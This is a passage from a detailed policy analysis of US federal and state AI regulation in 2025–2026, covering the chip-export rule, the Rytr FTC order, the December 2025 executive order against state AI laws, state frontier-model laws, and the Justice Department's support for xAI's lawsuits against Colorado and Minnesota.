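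These are good reasons to repeal the rule, but they don't explain why BIS suspended it by press release. GAO assumed that BIS would need the usual notice and comment to repeal it, but the export statute exempts BIS from that procedure. The bureau used this exemption in November 2026, when its new rule took effect three days after it filed the text, with comments to follow. It could have done the same in May 2025, or published a short rule postponing the deadline. White House review would have taken some time, but the president controls that review.

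The best defence of using a press release is that the compliance deadline was two days away. The announcement spared companies from starting to comply with requirements that BIS meant to abolish. This could justify a few weeks of nonenforcement, perhaps a few months, but not a year and a half. Miller & Chevalier mention heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which probably account for some of the delay. But BIS loosened another chip control by formal rule during the same period. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

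### The Rytr order

The FTC's case concerned a much smaller target, Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant that included a tool for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of breaking the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It argued first that Rytr had given customers the means to deceive people, citing records that showed some had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. It also called the service unfair, saying it could produce reviews without regard for accuracy and had little or no legitimate use.

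Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the Commission approved, over two dissents, an order that banned the company from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI called for an action plan, which the White House published that July. The plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". The consent order against the AI company Rytr was the first to be set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Commission cancelled it on 22 December 2025, 371 days after approving it. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that only two of the Commission's five seats were occupied at the time, both by Republicans. One of the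 two commissioners was the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original order.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argued that the complaint had never described a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, or that it knew customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. The service could also be used honestly, to give a real customer a first draft to edit. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, the commissioners wrote that the complaint's theory would make the makers of pencils and word processors liable too. They concluded that an order correcting no violation could only burden innovation.

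The pencil comparison goes too far, since Rytr offered a tool made specifically for reviews. The commissioners' objection that the FTC had not shown any harm is stronger. But they were too quick to conclude from gaps in the complaint that Rytr had broken no law. The FTC settled before it had to prove its case, so those gaps don't establish what a trial would have found.

Setting aside the Rytr order was a better method than the chip announcement. The Commission published its legal reasoning and ended the company's obligation completely, so Rytr knew its legal position. Ferguson had made the main argument in September 2024, before the action plan existed, so the plan probably affected the timing more than the commissioners' view of the law. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* nonetheless treats the decision as a sign of how the FTC will handle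 other AI products that have both lawful and unlawful uses.

The process was weak because nobody involved had a reason to defend the old order. The FTC normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before changing an order against it. Rytr consented and waived that right, so the cancellation took effect at once. Consumers had no equivalent right. In *Consumer Federation of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1975), a federal appeals court dismissed a consumer group's petitions because the FTC Act allows only those whom an order requires to stop a practice to seek review. A group could try an ordinary lawsuit in a lower court, but it would have trouble showing an injury because the FTC's complaint against Rytr had not identified any published false review.

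## The December 2025 order against state AI laws, and how states responded

Revoking Biden's order and suspending the chip rule changed only federal policy. States had meanwhile written their own AI laws, which a president generally cannot preempt without Congress, so the administration's allies went to Congress first.

### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. Senate rules let a budget bill of this kind pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

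Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which gives states federal money for internet access. States would have had to choose between the money and enforcing their AI laws. The first Senate text put only $500 million of new funding at risk, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a later version still endangered the whole $42 billion program. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

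Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes their compromise, which would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, which the Senate did on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican opponents had argued the moratorium would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe states' rights. The Senate was less united than the margin suggests, because Cruz also voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

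Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption, by adding it to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December for lack of support. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) refers to two failed attempts by the party's leadership before Trump turned to an executive order. He signed the order on 11 December 2025, 163 days after the Senate vote.

Disagreement kept Congress from enacting the moratorium. The Senate rejected it 26 days after the committee published its text, which fits poorly with the pacing argument's premise that Congress is too slow to act.

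The vote may also matter in court. In the steel seizure case, Congress's earlier rejection of seizure counted against Truman. The comparison is inexact, since the Senate only removed a provision from one bill and Trump's order does not impose a moratorium. But the order revives the idea of tying broadband money to a state's AI laws.

### What the order tells officials to do

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives instructions only to federal officials.

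| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | Federal agencies | Decide whether they may attach similar conditions to other grants | None |
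| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce names the laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a recommendation for legislation | None |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, which is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Conflict with a president's policy does not make a state law unlawful, so government lawyers need another ground. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment.

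Commerce's evaluation must at least identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The second category could include state safety laws, because they require developers to publish and report information. The evaluation must also name the laws that the task force should consider challenging. Commerce missed the deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

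Section 5(a) covers "non-deployment" money, which is what remains of a state's BEAD grant after it has paid for internet connections. States with laws on Commerce's list would lose access to this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves unclear how much they could lose.

Section 5(b) requires agencies to consider making other discretionary grants conditional on a state "not enacting" a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. Commerce's list covers laws, not pending bills, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) points out, but section 5(b) gave legislators a reason to worry about bills too.

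The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had to wait for Commerce to name the laws, so any delay in naming them also delayed the FCC's deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s task rests on an unusual legal theory that a state law would have to give way if it forced a model to give untrue answers, because the company could not obey both that law and the federal ban on deception. The FTC had to explain when this would happen, but only in a non-binding policy statement.

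Finally, David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, and the president's science adviser were to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
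- other topics to be decided later.

These exemptions limit only what the two advisers may propose to Congress, not the task force, Commerce's list or the funding conditions. KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, described child safety more broadly, as an exception to federal preemption. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the order contains no such limit on enforcement.

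### What the order did not change

The order did not cancel any state law. California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order, and companies had to obey the law.

The order also did not set a federal safety standard to replace the state laws it attacked. Trump wrote that the administration must work with Congress on a national standard, but that "until such a national standard exists" officials should act against the most onerous state laws. The FCC proceeding came closest to a substitute, but it concerned only reporting and disclosure, and the order asked the commission only to consider "whether to adopt" a standard. In January 2025, Trump had already revoked the instruction to collect safety reports from developers. If the task force had immediately won every case, developers would have had no comparable federal duty.

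### The three stated reasons and the states' replies

Trump's first reason for the order was that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. Some start-ups see this as a problem. Engine, a group that lobbies for them, wrote in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

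Emanuel Jones, a Democratic state senator in Georgia, defended the variety of state AI laws, saying that states know best which standards suit their communities (*Trump wants states to back down on AI laws*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, instead argued that the states were reducing the variety themselves. She said New York's frontier law built on California's to create a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Government Technology.

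Hochul's answer is the better one for frontier models. The state laws on those models share most of their definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly every start-up. The number 50 is also misleading, because MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, finds that most state AI laws either do things like set up study committees and guide school curriculums or place no duties on companies that develop or deploy models. But the patchwork argument is stronger for chatbots, insurance and employment, where states have passed many separate rules that smaller companies must follow.

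Trump's second reason was that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias" in models. His only example was a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force" models to produce false results. Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025) says the law is meant to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems. That purpose doesn't require false answers, though a company worried about liability might adjust a model's results. Colorado officials had their own doubts about the law. The state had postponed it to June 2026, the Democratic governor had supported a federal moratorium, and legislators later replaced it with a narrower one. The objection has little to do with the frontier laws, which concern catastrophic risks.

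The third reason was that states "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". New York's frontier law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such express limit and may reach companies elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even with its limit, New York's law can still affect what companies do in other states, because a company that offers one model nationwide can't easily follow New York's rules only in New York. Regulation beyond state borders is probably the administration's best objection to the frontier laws, although a state law isn't unconstitutional merely because it has effects in other states.

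Some of the strongest objections to the order came from Trump's own party. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, questioned whether an executive order could preempt state law. In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal officials pressing legislators to abandon AI bills. They called state efforts "fully consistent with conservative principles", Axios reported.

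### The frontier-model laws

California, New York and Illinois went ahead with laws on frontier models that share the same basic design. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. In California and New York, a model counts as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, the same threshold Biden had set for most models in the order that Trump revoked.

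| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
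| Notable feature | Protection for whistleblowers | A dedicated oversight office | Yearly independent audits |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's law as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. The California and New York laws go further in some respects than the federal reporting rule that Commerce never finished, because developers must publish their safety plans and can face penalties for not following them.

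New York's law became much weaker before it was final. The legislature had passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing unsafe models, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul opened negotiations with text almost identical to California's law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The final agreement dropped the ban and used revenue instead of computing cost to decide which developers would face the most extensive requirements. Legislators did win a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

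In her memo, Hochul gave a reason for the compromise that did not involve Trump's order: the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York points to the influence of technology companies on the California text that Hochul borrowed. Trump's order, issued in the same month that Hochul signed the bill, may have added to the pressure for a compromise, but she presented the result as defiance of Washington, writing that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you".

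After the order, Illinois legislators passed their bill almost unanimously. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws make up about 40% of the American AI market.

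Illinois legislators rejected Washington's case for uniform AI rules but apparently wanted uniformity within their own state. Their act includes a preemption clause that reserves AI regulation to the state and displaces local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Bills that legislators shelved

The order had its clearest effect in Virginia, where Democrats controlled the legislature. Cliff Hayes, the chair of the House of Delegates' technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost the state too much or clash with Trump's order, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). The committee postponed bills on chatbots that encourage self-harm and on health insurers' use of AI. Hayes also dropped his own bill on bots that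 buy up concert tickets, and turned another of his bills, on certifying trustworthy AI providers, into a study.

The members did this without knowing which laws Commerce would call onerous. At a hearing on 23 February, 16 days before the list was due, Hayes recommended postponing the insurance bill because it might endanger federal money. The amount at stake was unclear. Hayes cited $300 million in an interview with the broadcaster Radio IQ, carried by WHRO (2026), and more than $800 million at the hearing, while WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) put the figure at $1.48 billion. That is roughly Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, although the order threatened only the part left over after building networks.

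Apart from the money, Hayes thought that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, said in February that the concerns about funding were real. Later, in Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026), he called the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly and argued that Virginia could have sued if it lost the money.

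In Louisiana, six legislators shelved seven of nearly 20 AI bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). One of them, Republican Vincent Cox, gave up two bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office asked him to withdraw them. He liked the bills but said rural Louisiana needed the broadband money. The shelved bills included limits on how chatbots interact with children, even though the White House had said in a policy paper of 20 March that states should remain free to protect children. Bills against AI-generated sexual images of minors continued to advance, with unanimous votes.

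The White House intervened more directly in Utah. HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large AI companies to write safety and child protection plans and would have protected employees who reported concerns. On 12 February a White House office sent legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo cited neither the order nor any legal objection. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House majority leader set the bill aside days later and that it never received a final vote. Political pressure within the Republican Party seems to have stopped the bill, and the White House could have applied that pressure without an executive order.

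The order's effect in Florida is harder to judge. The state Senate passed DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which would have required parental consent before minors could use companion chatbots, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up. He said the federal government should regulate AI and cited Trump's order, and the administration had also contacted him to discourage the bill, according to Caputo (2026) in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*. But WLRN (2026) reported that Perez had been feuding with DeSantis since taking over the House the year before. When DeSantis called a special session in April, Perez limited it to redrawing congressional districts and dropped AI and the governor's other topics, so he might well have blocked the bill without the order.

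In all these cases, legislators shelved bills. Governors' vetoes offer less evidence. Maine's governor, for example, vetoed a moratorium on data centres, but that subject is on the order's list of exemptions.

### How far the figures show a deterrent effect

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Engine counted more than 1,500 bills in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, has the best comparison of enactments.

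| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced (MultiState for 2025, Engine for 2026) | 1,208 | More than 1,500 |
| AI laws enacted by 1 July (Brennen) | 121 | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by 1 July (Brennen) | 39 | 29 |
| Data-centre laws enacted by 1 July (Brennen) | 27 | 28 |

States kept introducing bills despite the threat. The number of AI laws passed fell by about 10%, while the number of states passing them fell by about a quarter, so the states that still legislated passed more on average, about 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1. This pattern is consistent with the order deterring some states and not affecting the rest.

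The legislative calendar explains part of the drop, however. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Ten more states that had not passed an AI law were still in session on 1 July. If all ten passed one, the 2026 total would reach 39, compared with 46 in all of 2025.

If the broadband threat had driven the decline, states with more money at stake should have passed fewer laws. States with a new AI law did have a lower average BEAD allocation ($742.2 million) than those without one ($920.9 million), but California and Texas account for most of the gap. Brennen expected California, with about $1.86 billion, to pass a law later in the year. Counting it among the states with laws would bring the averages to $779.6 million for states with laws and $873.7 million for those without. (Brennen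 gives these two averages the other way round, which is arithmetically impossible.) Also leaving out Texas, which has about $3.3 billion and had no regular session, lowers the average for states without laws to about $745 million, below the average for states with them. These figures are also whole allocations, not the leftover money that the order threatened.

Party control was also only weakly related to whether a state passed an AI law. By July, 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

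More basically, counts of laws give a study committee the same weight as the Illinois audit requirement. Trackers also differ in what they include. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 AI laws and Brennen's centre counted 159, while *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) put the number at roughly 100. The gaps between these totals are larger than the fall of 12 laws that Brennen found between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so only changes within a single tracker's counts mean much.

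The subjects of the new laws may be better evidence of the order's effect than their number. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight of them in states under full Republican control, and several laws restricting data centres. The order's list of exemptions included both child safety and data centres. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the order singled out, nearly disappeared. Brennen thinks the order probably influenced these choices but notes that chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. State legislators were also already retreating from broad AI bills before the order, because governors vetoed them or thought them too hard on industry.

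It is also unclear how many AI laws states would have passed in 2026 without the order. By MultiState's count, state AI laws grew by 45% between 2024 and 2025. The order may have prevented far more than 12 laws if that growth would otherwise have continued, or very few if legislatures had already passed the easier bills. Statements by legislators in Virginia and Louisiana are better evidence than these totals. They support the narrower conclusion that the order helped stop particular bills in at least those two states, before Commerce had named any state law as onerous.

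## The Justice Department's cases against state AI laws

The December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. To sue, the Justice Department needed a state law to challenge and a legal argument that a judge might accept. It made its first filing 134 days after Trump signed the order.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the order's deadline. Her memo to all employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), repeats the order's complaint about a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. Lee (2026) quotes the memo as saying that the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.

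Bondi named herself chair and made the associate attorney general vice chair, according to MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026). The group was to consult David Sacks about which laws to challenge. The memo's possible grounds for a challenge, which Board Stewardship's *US Justice Department Forms Task Force To Challenge State AI Laws* lists, closely follow those in the order. (The department formed a separate group in November 2026 to police the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

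The department took another 105 days to join its first case. Commerce had missed its deadline for suggesting targets, and the case came instead from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued Colorado on 9 April. The department joined 15 days later. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. In August the department also supported xAI in Minnesota.

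| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the law | Discrimination by AI systems | Tools that make fake nude images |
| xAI sued | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Time left before the law was due to take effect | 82 days | 5 days |
| The department filed | 24 April, as a party | 18 August, without becoming a party |
| Its main argument | The law violates equal protection | The law goes further than federal law |
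| What happened to the law | The state agreed not to enforce it, then replaced it | A judge left it in force, then an appeals court put it on hold |

Neither case concerns the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI is also challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in that case in July arguing for more transparency of that kind.

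### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, home, loan or school place. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" mattered most in the later lawsuit because it extended the definition to systems that unintentionally disadvantaged a group.

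The companies that developed these systems had different duties from those that used them:

- Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. They also had to tell their customers how they had trained a system and what risks it carried, and to report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days.
- Companies using a system had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's effects every year. They had to tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them. Anyone the decision went against could get an explanation and appeal, to a human where feasible.

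Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so if the attorney general promised not to, companies would face little risk of penalties under it.

### How the department joined the Colorado case

Sources disagree about what the department did on 24 April. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest that day and became a party only when it filed a complaint on 5 May. A statement of interest only gives the government's views on someone else's case, while a party can ask for its own court order and can appeal.

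The court's stamp shows that the Justice Department filed its complaint in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April. The department accurately said that it had "moved to intervene", since an outsider needs a judge's permission to join a lawsuit. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico gave permission within hours, according to Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*.

### The equal protection argument

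The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department said the law compelled developers to discriminate, because they could prevent unintended differences between groups only by taking race or sex into account. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. With both arguments, the department turned the December order's complaint about "ideological bias" into a constitutional claim.

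The claim about compelled discrimination has some support in earlier cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after too few Black candidates scored well. The Court decided the case under employment law, but Justice Antonin Scalia warned that it would one day have to decide whether laws against unintended disparities conflict with equal protection.

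Still, a developer can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by correcting poor data or removing a variable, such as a postcode, that stands in for race. The argument would also apply to federal employment and housing laws, which have long prohibited some practices with unjustified unequal effects. A judge might well hesitate to cast doubt on those laws in a case about software.

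The objection to the diversity exemption was probably stronger, because the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of racial preferences since it ended them in university admissions in 2023. But winning on that point might not have achieved much. The exemption covered efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers, and a court could have struck it down and left the rest of the law in place.

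The department may have chosen this ground partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join someone else's equal protection lawsuit when it concerns race, colour, religion, sex or national origin and is of general public importance. Starting its own case would have been riskier, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980) that the government could not sue on its own to protect citizens' Fourteenth Amendment rights unless a statute allowed it to.

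### The agreement not to enforce, and the new law

On the afternoon the department asked to join, Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, and xAI told the court in a joint filing that the state would not enforce the law for the time being. Domenico approved the arrangement the same day. He also cancelled a conference set for 16 June and suspended the deadlines in the case, Cole reported.

xAI had thus obtained most of what an injunction would have given it, 15 days after suing and without having to prove anything. It is hard to say how much the department contributed. The agreement was between Colorado and xAI, and they may well have been negotiating it before the department filed.

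In May 2026 Colorado legislators replaced the 2024 law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. No judge had ruled on the equal protection argument when the old law was replaced. Federal courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot, so the department would need to redirect its complaint at the new law to get a ruling. Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that a new federal proposal still singled out Colorado's old rules for criticism.

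### Did the federal lawsuit change Colorado's law?

The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced Colorado's decision to replace its AI law. The December order had singled out the law, the Justice Department challenged it in April, and the state replaced it in May. An undecided legislator could reasonably have seen the lawsuit as a reason to stop defending the old text.

But Colorado started trying to change the law soon after passing it, well before Trump signed the December order. Polis voiced reservations when he signed the law, and the next month he, Weiser and the bill's main sponsor publicly promised to revise it. A bill to do so failed in the spring of 2025. That August, legislators used a special session to move the starting date from February to June 2026, which gave them one more regular session to find a compromise. Cooper and colleagues note that criticism came from both parties.

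The legislative calendar also explains why the change came in May. Colorado's constitution limits the regular session to 120 days, so it had to end in mid-May, and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. Legislators who wanted to replace the law before it took effect had to act by then, whether or not anyone sued. Weiser's promise not to enforce the law made replacing it less urgent.

Pressure within the state therefore better explains why Colorado replaced its law. The Justice Department's case may have helped the side that wanted a narrower law, and it probably led to Weiser's agreement in April, though xAI's own suit might have been enough for that. Colorado is weak evidence that the federal government can force a state to give up an AI law it wants to keep.

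### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota had much less doubt about its law. Nudification tools turn an ordinary photo of a person into a realistic fake nude. House File 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users make such images of identifiable people. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) points out that this law targets the companies that make the tools, whereas earlier laws on fake images targeted users.

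Minnesota enacted the ban on 7 May 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days after a new editing feature became available. Around 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it neither knew of an image nor wanted users to make it. Robert Dunn, xAI's lawyer, also objected that it made no exception for consent, art or parody. The company said it already banned the conduct and had even sued users who got around its filters. Minnesota replied that terms of service were not enough, because the company could act only after someone had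 seen an image and reported it.

On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, this time without becoming a party. It was signed by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office also makes him vice chair of the task force. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department said it shared Minnesota's aim but the state had drafted the law too broadly. Federal law requires a person to have acted knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for images of adults, applies only where there was no consent. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department argued that because the law counts a breast as an intimate part, it could even cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

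These criticisms are reasonable, and Minnesota could address most of them by amending the text. The department made a weaker argument when it cited an executive order to warn that states must not hinder national and economic security. An executive order cannot preempt a state law, so a judge had no reason to give that warning legal weight.

The filing was also hard to reconcile with the White House's December promise not to target state laws that protect children. Minnesota's ban covers adults too, but the state defended it largely as a measure against child sexual abuse images. However, the department did not ask the judge to block the ban and took no position on the injunction.

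### The ruling of 4 September and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The injunction would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour it.

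Frank ruled on harm and the public interest without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). xAI sued nearly three months after Minnesota enacted the law, and he thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", because nobody disputed the harm these images cause.

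The ruling left grounds for an appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, counts as irreparable harm. If the law restricts protected speech, a three-month delay is a fairly weak reason to let the restriction continue. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit had upheld a denial of relief based on delay that February, in a case about Minnesota's law on political deepfakes, but that the politician who sought relief had waited 16 months.

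On 2 October the same appeals court put the nudification ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The law had been in force for 62 days. The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in early November (Kosseff, *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, 2026).

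An appeals court has stopped Minnesota from enforcing a state AI law, at least for now, in a case where the department supported xAI. There is no evidence that the department's filing caused this. Frank ruled against xAI 17 days after receiving the filing, and the appeals judges gave no reasons for their decision. xAI would have made its free speech argument to them even without the filing.

### Why the interstate commerce argument is missing

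The department based neither case on the two specific grounds that the December order had suggested, interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations. In Colorado it relied on equal protection, which fits only the order's catch-all category of laws that are "otherwise unlawful". In Minnesota it compared the ban with federal statutes, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. That act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a complaint. The comparison comes closer to a preemption argument, but a state may usually prohibit more than Congress has, unless Congress intended otherwise.

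The department could hardly argue that federal regulations preempted state AI laws, because the administration had left few federal AI rules for those laws to conflict with.

A Supreme Court case about pigs is a different obstacle, this time to the commerce argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly targets protectionism, such as a state taxing its neighbours' goods more heavily than its own.

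In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. The farmers conceded that the law treated producers in California and other states the same way. They argued that a state law is nearly always unconstitutional if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

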